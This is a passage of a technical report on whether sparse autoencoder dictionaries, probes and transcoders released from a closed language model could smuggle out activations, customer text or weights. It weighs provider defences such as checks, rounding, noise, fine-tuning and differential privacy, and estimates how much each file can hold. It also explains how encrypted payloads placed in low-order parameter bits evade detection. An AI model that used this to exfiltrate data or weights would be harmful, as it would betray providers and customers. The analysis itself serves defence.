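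A provider could use this software on probes with few changes. Version 2.0.1 of SACRO-ML, released in September 2026, supports classifiers built with two common machine-learning libraries, and a linear probe is a simple classifier. A dictionary doesn't assign classes, so the provider would have to rewrite the attacks to use reconstruction error instead. LiRA would also take a lot of compute. A demonstration on the software's project page trains 100 comparison models. For the running example, that would mean training 100 dictionaries of 2.15 billion parameters each.

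The newest versions include tests that examine a model's structure and need less computation. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Models* (2026) found that the models these tests flagged were usually vulnerable to membership attacks, but that the tests missed other vulnerable models. A bad result is therefore a good reason to refuse release, but passing doesn't establish that the model is safe.

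### Membership tests don't detect payloads

Membership tests measure accidental retention. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, separate this leakage from deliberate attacks and link it partly to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Models without such a gap can leak too, but they cite experiments in which membership attacks were right more than 70% of the time when a classifier's accuracy was over 12 percentage points higher on its training data, and up to 100% of the time when the gap was over 25 points.

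Membership tests can miss a payload because they examine a model's answers, which a payload in the low-order bits of the parameters barely changes. The newsgroup classifier that carried 70% of its training documents sorted posts as accurately as one without a payload, so a membership test would probably have given the same result for both. A payload may also have nothing to do with the training data. If a thief hid some of the closed model's weights in a dictionary, a test for which texts were in the training set would not check for those weights.

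According to its documentation, SACRO-ML's attacks aren't intended for models that contain embedded data, and users should be cautious with many deep-learning models for the same reason. A provider should still run membership tests if researchers train on customers' conversations, but it shouldn't count a good result as evidence that there is no payload.

### Checks for dictionaries

The most obvious check is to measure the reconstruction error and the number of active latents on held-out activations, as is usually done. This is easier for a provider than for a hospital, which has to set aside scarce patient records, because the provider can generate new activations at any time. The check catches crude payloads, and it also reveals memorisation if the error is much lower on the training data than on new data.

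A dictionary's good scores are weak evidence that training determined its parameters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed fixed at random values. The fixed versions were only modestly worse when their reconstructions replaced a language model's activations. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point did about as well as a fully trained dictionary, and sometimes better. The decoder holds half of a dictionary's parameters, so a provider that looks only at these scores could approve a file in which half the numbers depend little on the model.

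The provider could expose such a decoder by comparing the file with a dictionary it trained itself. For each of the researcher's latents, the provider can find the most similar latent in its own dictionary and calculate the cosine between their decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a random direction in 8,192 dimensions, the best match among 131,072 latents will have a cosine of only about 0.05. Two honestly trained dictionaries may learn different concepts, so some of their latents will match poorly too, but if hardly any latent scores above 0.05, the decoder is almost certainly untrained.

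The provider can also compare summary figures, such as the reconstruction error or how often latents activate. It needs several honest dictionaries for this, because it can't tell from one how much honest runs vary. If it trains 19 under the same conditions as the researcher's, and the researcher's is also honest, the researcher's has a 5% chance of scoring worst of the 20 on a given measure. With 20 measures, an honest dictionary would score worst on at least one fairly often, so the provider should treat a single bad score as a reason to investigate. Training 19 dictionaries is also expensive, and a provider willing to train even one could release that one instead of the researcher's.

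When the provider looks for latents that never activate, it has to run enough text to avoid deleting those that are merely rare. A latent that activates on a fraction f of tokens stays silent through N tokens with probability of about

e^(−fN)

For a latent that activates once in a million tokens, 4.6 million tokens reduce this to 1%.

A thief can easily make an otherwise useless latent activate now and then, so the provider should also measure whether each latent contributes anything. Removing latent i raises the squared error on an activation x by

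zᵢ² ‖vᵢ‖² + 2 zᵢ vᵢ · (x − x̂)

The provider can calculate, in a single pass over the test data, how much the error increases on average when each active latent is removed. If the average increase for a latent is zero or negative, the dictionary works at least as well without it, and the provider can delete it. This forces a payload into latents that reduce error, where large changes to the parameters cause a measurable increase in error.

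Finally, the provider can check the parameter values for signs of hidden data. In a dictionary with no hidden data, the values usually form a smooth distribution, with most close to zero. Unencrypted text or images tend to leave repeated patterns, and a payload stored in the leading digits may change the distribution. This check takes little effort and is worth running, but it catches only careless thieves, because encryption removes the patterns.

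### Why a clean result isn't proof

No set of checks can certify that a dictionary carries no payload. Suppose a provider's tests pass 99% of clean dictionaries. A thief can encrypt a payload so that it looks like random digits, then put it where a clean dictionary's digits would look random anyway. A test that could tell the two kinds of dictionary apart could also tell encrypted data from random digits, which good encryption is designed to make impossible in practice. The tests will therefore also pass about 99% of dictionaries with a payload hidden this way.

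The argument applies only to digits that would look random in an honest dictionary. The last digits of a parameter probably qualify, since they depend on the random seed, the order of the data and the way a GPU rounds its sums. The leading digits mostly don't, because the dictionary needs them to work. Checks can therefore limit the size of a payload. But a provider can't calculate that limit without knowing how much of an honest dictionary is effectively random, and nobody has measured this. Only a provider that can repeat the training from a fixed recipe knows what every digit should be.

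Checks still make theft harder. To pass all of them, a thief needs a dictionary that reconstructs well, has no idle latents and resembles an honestly trained one, which takes more skill than writing stolen data into a file. Ritchie and colleagues point out that detailed reviews are feasible because researchers ask to export a trained model far less often than ordinary statistical results. They also suggest letting only highly trusted researchers train models.

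Even a good detector leaves the provider to decide what to do with each suspicious file. *GrayShield* notes that existing detectors for hidden malware identify suspicious models but don't remove any malware in them. A provider that alters every file doesn't have to decide which ones contain hidden data.

### Rounding and overwriting

The most predictable alteration is to discard the last digits of every parameter. One way is to round each parameter and store fewer bits. Another is to overwrite the last bits with a pattern unrelated to their old contents, which keeps the file the same size.

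*GrayShield* tests both on four language and image models that carried real malware in the lowest 19 bits of each 32-bit parameter. Before treatment, a thief could recover the malware perfectly. After overwriting, about half of the recovered bits were correct, no better than guessing, and the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Rounding to 8 bits worked about as well but changed the parameters more. Neither random noise nor brief fine-tuning reliably reduced recovery to chance, and noise left about 69% of the malware's bits correct on average.

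If the provider overwrites every bit in a chosen set without looking at the original values, the new bits provably contain no information about the old ones, however the payload was encoded. But any payload in bits the provider leaves unchanged, such as the signs or leading digits, survives completely.

Providers gain little from overwriting dictionaries in this way if they already use a 16-bit format, because one common 16-bit format drops 16 of the 19 bits overwritten in *GrayShield*'s test. To destroy more, the provider has to discard digits that might affect the dictionary's performance, although rounding the decoder to 8 bits should have almost no effect. Any remaining bit could still carry part of a payload, so rounding reduces the maximum size of a leak but doesn't make a payload within that limit any less likely to survive.

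### Noise

Noise also affects the digits that rounding leaves alone. The provider adds a small random number, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to every parameter, so a thief can recover the original numbers only approximately.

Information theory gives an exact limit on what gets through. If S is the variance of the parameters (the square of their spread) and N is the variance of the noise, then each parameter can carry at most

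½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

If the noise has a tenth of the parameters' standard deviation, S/N is 100 and up to 3.3 bits per parameter can survive. This limit applies to any method of hiding data, including those that repeat or spread out the payload to allow error correction.

The noise also makes the dictionary's reconstructions less accurate. Any random shift of the decoder vectors by a fraction ε adds about ε² times the reconstruction's squared length to the error. The table applies both formulas to the running example.

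| Noise, relative to the parameters' spread | Limit per parameter | Limit for the whole dictionary | Added error from the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 14 billion bits | 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 7.2 billion bits | 1% |
| 30% | 1.8 bits | 3.9 billion bits | 9% |
| 100% | 0.5 bits | 1.1 billion bits | 100% |

Adding noise can't reduce the limit to a small number of bits without ruining the dictionary. Reducing it to 131,000 bits, the size of one uncompressed activation, would take noise more than 100 times larger than the parameters.

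These limits are for a payload that replaces the dictionary entirely. A thief who needs a working dictionary can make only small changes, so less of the data will survive. If the payload's changes are as small as the noise, S/N is 1 and the limit falls to half a bit per parameter, which is still 1.1 billion bits in total, even with noise at 10% of the spread.

For the same added error, noise leaves less room for hidden data than rounding does. At an added error of 1%, noise leaves at most 3.3 bits per parameter, while rounding leaves between four and five. A provider could use both, adding the noise first.

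The noise limit has conditions that the format limit doesn't:

- The thief must not be able to predict the noise, so the provider has to keep its random seed secret.
- The parameters must not be unusually large. A thief could otherwise raise S, and with it the limit, by storing enormous numbers in latents that rarely activate. The provider should cap the length of every encoder and decoder vector.
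- The provider should release only one noisy copy. Someone with 100 copies that contain the same payload and different noise could average them and cut the noise to a tenth.

Noise in the encoder should do less harm than one might fear. It changes an active latent's score by a typical fraction of

ε / (√d cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the encoder vector and the activation. If 64 latents contribute about equally to an activation and point in unrelated directions, cos θ is roughly one eighth. With ε at 10% and d at 8,192, the score then changes by less than 1%. Some latents close to the sparsity threshold will still switch on or off, and the error will be larger if the activations have a large constant part that the encoder has to ignore. Nobody appears to have published a test of either effect as a defence for dictionaries, so a provider should first try its noise on an honest one.

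In Li and colleagues' hospital experiments, a network trained only to outline organs or tumours kept its performance until added noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01. Networks that shared layers with an image compressor tolerated only about 0.002 on CT scans and 0.003 on MRI scans. Noise made it impossible to rebuild any image from ordinary compressed codes. An attack adapted to noise still worked at levels the official task could tolerate, but it carried 30 to 40 times fewer images.

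Those noise levels don't transfer directly to a dictionary, because the harm depends on the size of the parameters. If each decoder vector has length 1, its 8,192 numbers have a typical size of only about 0.011. Noise of 0.01 would then add an error equal to about 80% of the reconstruction's squared length, making the dictionary effectively useless. Noise of 0.002 would add about 3%, and noise of 0.003 about 7%. A provider should therefore set the noise in proportion to the parameters' spread.

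Li and colleagues describe the hospital's choice as a dilemma between a safe model that works badly and a good one that might leak. A provider faces the same choice but has less at stake, because a slightly degraded dictionary can still support research, whereas a worse tumour detector may harm patients.

### Fine-tuning by the provider

Fine-tuning means briefly continuing to train a finished model. Like added noise, it changes the parameters, but each change also helps the model with its official task, so a provider can make larger changes for the same loss of quality.

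Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, tested fine-tuning as a defense on medical classifiers that carried stolen images. They trained the early layers faster than the later ones, using a learning rate, which sets the size of each change, that fell from 0.01 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. They reasoned that the attacks depended on the early layers and that the features needed for classification were mostly in the later ones.

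They used three public collections. DermaMNIST has about 10,000 tiny pictures of skin lesions, ChestMNIST has about 112,000 chest X-rays, and MIMIC-CXR has about 54,000 at a higher resolution. They first tested Amit and colleagues' method of running a classifier backwards, with 1,000 stolen images for each of the first two collections and 100 for MIMIC-CXR. In the table, the first number in each cell measures how closely the stolen copies resemble the originals (100 means identical), and the number in brackets is the classifier's AUC. A provider wants a low first number and a high AUC.

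| Treatment before release | DermaMNIST | ChestMNIST | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 (88.1) | 85.4 (67.9) | 71.2 (49.7) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.2 (86.9) | 61.1 (67.9) | 54.2 (59.0) |
| Fine-tuning that also shrinks the parameters | 67.3 (86.8) | 59.7 (67.9) | 54.2 (59.0) |
| Setting random parameters to zero, then fine-tuning | 58.0 (86.9) | 43.8 (68.1) | 50.2 (59.3) |
| Adding noise, then fine-tuning | 39.0 (87.1) | 20.4 (67.8) | 53.2 (59.6) |
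| Removing small parameters, then fine-tuning | 38.1 (87.0) | 55.1 (71.4) | 49.5 (60.7) |
| Fine-tuning 100 times faster | 13.6 (85.9) | 23.0 (67.0) | 30.5 (50.0) |
| Alternating fast and slow fine-tuning | 12.1 (85.0) | 31.5 (66.5) | 42.0 (50.0) |
| Fast early layers, slow late layers | 11.5 (87.8) | 20.7 (74.3) | 13.3 (66.2) |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the copies fairly recognisable. The method of Thellier and colleagues did best or nearly best on every collection and took 27% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. It raised the AUC on the two X-ray collections because the hidden task had made those classifiers worse. On MIMIC-CXR, however, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 55.3%.

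The treatment also made the copies much less useful for training a new classifier. A classifier trained on 1,000 untreated copies from DermaMNIST reached an AUC of 81.7, while one trained on treated copies reached 51.1, barely better than guessing.

The second attack hid compressed images in the low-order bits, and every treatment destroyed them. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the classifier could not recover its performance after the layer-by-layer method, so a hospital would have done better with a gentler treatment. Thellier and colleagues warned that thieves could adapt, and in 2026 they reported that a later payload could still be recovered after fine-tuning, pruning and rounding to 4 bits. They concluded that such treatments are not enough on their own.

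Training early layers faster makes little sense for a dictionary, which has only an encoder and a decoder. In most designs, training changes a latent's vectors only when the latent is active, so fine-tuning leaves a latent that never activates unchanged and barely changes one that rarely activates. The medical classifiers probably shared this weakness to a lesser degree. For fine-tuning to work on a dictionary, the provider must first delete the latents that never activate, then train on enough text to activate the rare ones many times.

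Li and colleagues propose a safeguard that would catch the idle latents. The data's owner collects the researcher's code, confirms that the loss functions fit the official task, fine-tunes the model until all the parameters have changed substantially, and raises an alarm if any have not. For a dictionary, the provider can use its own standard loss function instead of collecting and checking the researcher's code. It should also decide beforehand what counts as a substantial change, because a parameter that moves by 0.1% still has its leading digits.

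The noise formula gives a rough idea of how far the parameters should move. If fine-tuning shifted each one by 10% of the spread, and a thief could predict nothing about the shifts, up to 3.3 bits per parameter could survive. More could survive in practice, because training pushes the parameters towards a better dictionary and a thief can predict some of that movement. Fine-tuning for longer helps, but starting again from random values would be more reliable, which amounts to the provider training the dictionary itself.

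Fine-tuning should harm reconstruction quality the least, since more training normally improves a dictionary or leaves it about as good. However, it may change what the latents mean. A researcher who has already established that latent 40,112 responds to deception would have to test that claim again on the altered dictionary. The provider can avoid most of this retesting by altering the dictionary before the researcher runs the main experiments and letting the researcher use only the altered version from then on.

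### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result hardly depends on any single record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and M a training method with some randomness in it. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

Here ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the noise level above. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by only about 10%. Neural networks are usually trained with a slightly weaker version of this guarantee. At each training step, the program limits how much any one record can influence the parameters, then adds noise to the combined update. SACRO-ML automatically switches to such methods where they exist.

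Differential privacy's guarantee holds only if the training program follows the method. A researcher could claim that their code does so while it writes arbitrary data into the file, so the provider has to run the training itself, which already prevents most payloads. Adding noise to a finished model isn't enough to provide the guarantee. Li and colleagues describe their noise tests as basic differential privacy, but the formal guarantee also requires a limit on how much one record could have changed the parameters, and a thief's code doesn't have to enforce that limit.

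Differential privacy is also a poor fit for a closed model's weights. It hides what is particular to one record, whereas every activation depends on the same weights. Replacing those weights would change all the records at once, and when k records change, the guarantee weakens from a factor of e^ε to e^(kε). The method can therefore reveal at most about 1.44kε bits about anything that k records have in common, or 1.44 billion bits for a billion activations with ε at 1. Lowering that limit to 1,000 bits would require ε below one millionth, which would take so much noise that the dictionary could learn almost nothing.

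Differential privacy is much better suited to customers' conversations, where the aim is to hide what one person wrote. The provider has to treat everything from one customer as a single record. If it protected each activation separately with ε at 1, a customer whose conversations came to 1,000 tokens would have a combined factor of e^1000, which is no protection.

Differentially private training would remove some of the latents safety researchers look for. A latent that exists because of a few customers' conversations reveals something about those customers, which the training is meant to prevent. But the training can't distinguish a latent for somebody's medical history from one for a rare kind of dangerous request, so it would tend to lose both. Researchers could recover the latents for dangerous requests by writing many examples of such requests and training on them without the added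 noise.

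## How many activations or weights a dictionary can carry

A limit on a dictionary's size protects a provider only if a thief can do little harm with the bits it allows. Supporters of releasing dictionaries can argue that one activation is worth almost nothing and that a large model's weights would never fit in one file. Opponents can answer that some secrets are small and that researchers will ask for many files. To judge these arguments, a provider has to work out how many activations or weights fit within its limit.

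### Two activations for every latent

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both as long as an activation, so a dictionary with m latents has room for 2m raw activations if its file stores each number as precisely as the model does. This count doesn't depend on the model's width, d, because activations and dictionary vectors both have length d. A linear probe has a single vector of length d, so it has room for one activation.

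If the precision differs, the number of activations that fit is

N = 2m × r / b

where r is the number of bits a thief can use in each parameter, and b is the number of bits the thief keeps for each of the activation's d numbers.

For the running example, 2m is 262,144. The offsets, thresholds and constant vector can hold another 33. A payload that large would leave no working dictionary, so the table also shows smaller values of r. The rows for 6 and 2 bits assume that the dictionary needs about as much precision as Song and colleagues' early classifiers did, which nobody has tested. The row for 3.6 bits uses the rate that Morris and colleagues measured when language models memorised random data. The last column counts weight matrices of 8,192 by 32,768 numbers, a common size for the largest matrices in a model of this width.

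| Bits used per parameter | Total bits | Activations at 16 bits per number | Activations at 4 bits per number | Weight matrices at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (format limit) | 34.4 billion | 262,144 | 1,048,576 | 32 |
| 6 | 12.9 billion | 98,304 | 393,216 | 12 |
| 3.6 | 7.7 billion | 59,000 | 236,000 | 7 |
| 2 | 4.3 billion | 32,768 | 131,072 | 4 |
| 16, in a linear probe | 131,088 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

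Only the two 16-bit rows are limits that no thief can exceed. The 3.6-bit row is uncertain even as a description of ordinary training, since the 16-bit models that Morris and colleagues tested stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, depending on their shape. At those rates, the dictionary could carry between 47,000 and 65,000 raw activations.

Even the format limit of 262,144 activations is small compared with the data a dictionary learns from. It would cover one layer's activations for about two novels' worth of text. When Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, a rate that would reach the limit in 19 seconds. According to Goodfire, training a useful dictionary takes tens of millions of tokens for a smaller model and billions for one as large as Kimi. A thief therefore couldn't train a good dictionary on the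 raw activations the example file can hold.

A provider can halve the amount of hidden data a dictionary can carry by releasing only the decoder, which has one vector per latent. The researcher would still have each latent's direction, but would have to ask the provider to run the encoder.

### Dictionaries that developers have trained

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes dictionaries with 131,072 latents, the same number as in the example, trained on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes much smaller ones, including one for Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers like the example's. The table compares these dictionaries with the one Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 in 2024.

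| Model | Latents | Room for raw activations | Activations used in training | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32,768 | 65,536 | 5 million | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 262,144 | 500 million | 0.05% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 32 million | 40 billion | 0.08% |

The smallest dictionary has room for the largest share of its training set because that set was tiny. Its developers trained it with 32-bit numbers, although the model ran with 16-bit ones. If they saved it at 32 bits, it would have room for 2.6% of the training set, at four activations per latent instead of two.

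Outsiders can't count the parameters in GPT-4's dictionary because OpenAI's paper doesn't give the model's width, but they can calculate how many activations the dictionary can hold from the number of latents alone. About 7% of the latents were dead, meaning they hadn't activated in 10 million tokens, and these alone could hold more than 2 million activations.

Anthropic's largest dictionary from the same period had even more unused room. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million latents, enough to carry 68 million activations. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of those latents were alive, so deleting the rest would cut the room to 24 million activations.

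As a dictionary gets larger, the number of activations it has room for grows faster than the number needed to train it. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training a GPT-4 dictionary rose roughly with the number of latents to the power 0.65. A dictionary with ten times as many latents has room for ten times as many activations, but needs only about 4.5 times as many for training. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, so dictionaries for future models will probably have room for more activations, and for a larger share of those used in training.

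### When a set of dictionaries outweighs its model

A single dictionary has too little room for a large model's weights. At four bits each, the example file could hold less than 1% of a trillion weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights can take up much less space if the thief accepts slow decompression, which might shorten a theft from months to days. But fitting a trillion weights into the example file would require compressing each to 0.034 bits.

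A dictionary can carry a much larger share of a small model. The Llama-3.1-8B dictionary with 131,072 latents has about 1.07 billion parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, the file has room for 4.3 billion weights at four bits each, which is more than half the model.

The risk also grows when researchers want a dictionary for every layer. Let e be the number of latents for each number in the activation, so that m = ed. A dictionary then has 2ed² parameters. A standard language model has about 12d² weights per layer, 4d² of them in attention and 8d² in the sublayer that processes each token separately. With one dictionary per layer,

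parameters in the dictionaries / weights in the model ≈ 2ed² / 12d² = e / 6

The set is larger than the model when e is above 6. In the running example e is 16, and for the small dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* it is 4.

The rule leaves out the model's vocabulary tables and doesn't apply to mixture-of-experts models. Those models have far more weights for the same width because they contain many versions of the token-processing sublayer, though they use only a few for each token.

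*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows both cases. The team released 14 sets of dictionaries for seven open models, and each set has one dictionary per layer. Based on the published dimensions, the sets contain about 253 billion parameters in total, while the seven models have about 113 billion weights. The table covers one set for each of four models.

| Model | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Parameters in the set | Ratio to the model's weights |
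|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 65,536 | 19.3 billion | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 81,920 | 53.7 billion | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 48 | 131,072 | 25.8 billion | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 40 | 131,072 | 21.5 billion | 0.61 |

If Qwen3.5-27B were a closed model, one set of working dictionaries might carry nearly all of it. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 108 billion bits, and two spare bits in each of the set's parameters would hold 107 billion. The Qwen team released two sets for this model, with different levels of sparsity, which together would have more than enough capacity. This assumes that two bits per parameter are spare and that the thief's code can read the weights, which a provider can prevent.

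A trillion-parameter model is harder to carry. Suppose it has 60 layers and a researcher receives one example dictionary for each. The set has 129 billion parameters, so two to six spare bits per parameter would provide 0.26 to 0.77 bits for each of the model's weights. That is probably too little for a useful copy. With a million latents per dictionary, the set would have about a trillion parameters and provide two to six bits per weight, which could be enough. McDougall and colleagues made million-latent dictionaries for only four layers of each Gemma 3 model, so such a set would go well beyond what Google released.

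Google's dictionaries still have far more parameters than the Gemma models, because the team made many versions. It trained 12 sparse autoencoders for every layer of every model, covering three places in the layer, two sizes and two levels of sparsity. Including other tools, McDougall and colleagues trained more than a trillion parameters. The five Gemma 3 sizes have about 44 billion weights in total, or 89 billion if the chat versions count separately. Google DeepMind (2024) reported hundreds of billions of parameters for the first Gemma Scope.

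Even this collection could carry only a tiny fraction of the data that went into it. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, 55,000 times as much.

Some tools need far more parameters per latent than a dictionary does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The number of parameters therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives a size of 24,576 latents for GPT-2. If each of the model's 12 layers has that many, the transcoder has about 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as GPT-2. Each latent has an average of 7.5 vectors, compared with two in a dictionary, so the transcoder would have room for 2.2 million activations. A limit on the number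 of latents would not account for these extra vectors, so a provider should count parameters and bits.

### How far activations compress

A thief doesn't need exact copies of the activations. Rounding each number in an activation to four bits adds a squared error of about 2% of the numbers' variance, by the same formula as for rounding a decoder, assuming there are no extreme values. The Qwen team found that some activations were extremely large, most often at the first token of a text. It left these out of training, and a thief could leave them out too.

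Information theory shows how much further compression could go. Storing numbers so that a fraction D of their variance is lost takes at most

½ log₂(1/D) bits per number

with the best possible method. For a loss of 2%, that is 2.8 bits, and for a loss of 25% it is one bit. Independent numbers with a bell-shaped distribution need the full amount. The numbers in a real activation are related to one another, so they need less, but how much less varies from model to model.

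A working dictionary uses these relationships. If 64 latents are active, their identities and scores take up 2,112 bits, 1/62 the size of the raw activation. In this form, the example file could hold about 2 million activations with two spare bits in each parameter, and about 6 million with six. The 2m limit therefore applies only to raw copies. A thief who keeps the dictionary working can store many more activations because the file already contains the decoder that rebuilds them, though the copies would be only as good as the dictionary's reconstructions.

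A short English description can also hold the meaning of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in words and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance. One published description is about 1,400 characters long, or 11,200 bits uncompressed, which is less than a tenth of the size of a raw activation from the running example.

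This method wouldn't let a thief rebuild activations outside the boundary, because the second network is a large part of the closed model. But anyone could read the descriptions. They often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, a passage about a historical dynasty might produce a description that names a king the passage never mentions.

### What a thief could learn from activations

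Nikolaou and colleagues showed that someone who can run the model can recover the exact text behind its activations. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, with tests on medical dialogues and requests for coding help. Adding noise for differential privacy didn't prevent the recovery of text with a similar meaning, even when the noise made the model's answers much worse.

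A single activation can reveal the gist of a whole prompt. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a network that recovers a prompt's meaning from one activation of 2,048 numbers, even though that activation was only estimated from physical measurements of the device. This is possible because the activation the model uses to produce its next token depends on all the text before it. A thief who wanted the gist of customers' conversations might therefore need only one activation from each, and the example file has room for 262,144 of them.

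If the researcher's code can read the text, however, stealing the text takes far less space than stealing activations. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, while its activation takes 131,072 bits. The example file has room for 2 billion tokens. Two spare bits per parameter would hold about 250 million tokens, or 250,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Recovering text from activations matters mainly when a provider hides the text and lets the code see only activations. The experiments suggest that hiding the text in this way would protect customers poorly.

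A thief would still face some difficulty, because they need a way to read the activations after taking them out. The network that recovered the gist of prompts learned from 2.68 million pairs of prompts and activations, which its developers could generate because the model was public. For a closed model, a thief would have to take such pairs out too. If the researcher chose the training text, the file needs to hold only the activations. The example file can hold about a tenth of 2.68 million raw activations, and a million-latent dictionary can hold nearly 80%. Fewer pairs might be enough, but the published result doesn't give a minimum.

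Activations can also reveal weights. Suppose one step in a model multiplies a vector of 8,192 numbers by a matrix to produce 32,768 numbers. Each known pair of input and output vectors gives one equation for each output number, so 8,192 independent pairs determine the whole matrix, apart from rounding. Those pairs contain 336 million numbers and the matrix contains 268 million, so carrying out the pairs would take more space than carrying out the matrix. However, code that can read activations but not weights could calculate the weights inside the boundary and store those instead.

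Most of a model is harder to recover, because attention and nonlinear functions come between the matrices. A sparse autoencoder is also trained on activations from only one point, so its training data contains no matching inputs and outputs, whereas a transcoder's does. Even without a payload, a transcoder is a rough copy of the part of the model it imitates. The two transcoders in *CLT-Forge* account for about 75% of the variance in the outputs they predict. A provider should therefore treat a request for transcoders as a greater risk to its weights than a request for sparse autoencoders of the same size.

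A competitor could also train its own model to reproduce stolen activations. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so it could teach the model more than the next token alone does. But 262,144 activations cover very little text, and a competitor can buy large amounts of a closed model's output. A theft of this size would probably save a competitor little, though there seems to be no published measurement of how much.

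### Measurements that would show how small a harmful leak can be

Researchers could settle much of this on open models such as Gemma and Qwen, whose weights and dictionaries are already public, so the experiments would reveal no secrets.

The most useful measurement would be the number of spare bits in a dictionary's parameters. Researchers could find it by replacing more and more of each parameter with random bits until the dictionary fails the provider's tests. The result would show which row of the first table applies to a dictionary that has to keep working, and whether a full set of dictionaries could carry a model like Qwen3.5-27B.

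Another experiment could measure how prompt recovery depends on the number and precision of stolen activations. Researchers could repeat the 2.68-million-pair attack with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, and with activations stored at 16, four and one bits per number. They could measure the value of activations to a competitor by training two identical small models, giving only one of them another model's activations, and comparing how much computing each needs to reach the same performance. For weights, they would need to find out how many input-output pairs are needed to determine a nonlinear sublayer, and how easily someone with a few stolen layers could rebuild the rest.

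The answers could change what a provider decides to release. If 10,000 activations at four bits per number were enough to cause harm, a harmful leak could be as small as 328 million bits, and the example file can hold a hundred times that. Even a dictionary with 16,384 latents and four bits per parameter would be too large, so the provider could safely release only probes and selections of about 100 latents. If harm required 10 million activations at the same precision, a thief would need 328 billion bits, nearly ten times what the example file can hold. The provider could then release several dictionaries of that size before its running total reached 328 billion bits.

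## Whether honestly trained dictionaries and probes retain activations

If honest training often copies activations, a provider that runs a fixed recipe itself will still release copies, though the researcher can't choose which. The results of checks on a researcher's file would also be harder to interpret, because a copied activation would no longer be evidence of theft. Keeping the dictionary on the provider's systems or limiting its size works whether or not honest training often copies activations.

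### Probes as sums of activations

The simplest probe is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations of n examples that have a property, averages those of n examples that lack it, and subtracts:

w = (h₁⁺ + … + hₙ⁺)/n − (h₁⁻ + … + hₙ⁻)/n

With one example of each kind, w is exactly the difference between two activations, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. If there are 1,000 examples of each kind, w combines 2,000 activations into a single vector, and nobody can separate them from w alone.

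Releasing two versions of a probe can reveal more than releasing one. If the researcher adds one positive example to the original n and trains again, the difference between the two probes, multiplied by n + 1, is the new activation minus the old average. The common 16-bit formats keep only 8 or 11 significant binary digits, so rounding hides this difference once each class has between a few hundred and a few thousand examples. A provider should be wary of releasing two versions of a probe trained on fewer examples than that.

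Most probes come from minimising a loss instead of subtracting averages, but they are usually sums of activations too. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for the last linear layer of any network trained with a penalty on that layer's size. A linear probe is such a layer on top of a frozen model. Suppose training minimises the average logistic loss over n examples plus a penalty λ‖w‖². When training has fully converged, the gradient is zero:

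(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ + 2λw = 0

Rearranging gives

w = Σ αᵢhᵢ, where αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (2λn)

An example that the probe classifies confidently and correctly has pᵢ close to yᵢ, so it contributes almost nothing. The largest weights go to examples the probe gets wrong, often because their labels are wrong. When Yeh and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, the weights helped a simulated user find the errors. A mislabelled customer conversation therefore leaves a stronger trace in a provider's probe than a correctly labelled one.

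The penalty also affects how many examples contribute substantially to the probe. If it is very strong and the two classes are the same size, every pᵢ stays near one half and the probe points in the same direction as the difference between the class means. If it is weak, a few difficult examples may dominate the sum, and a probe trained on 1,000 activations could consist mostly of 20 of them.

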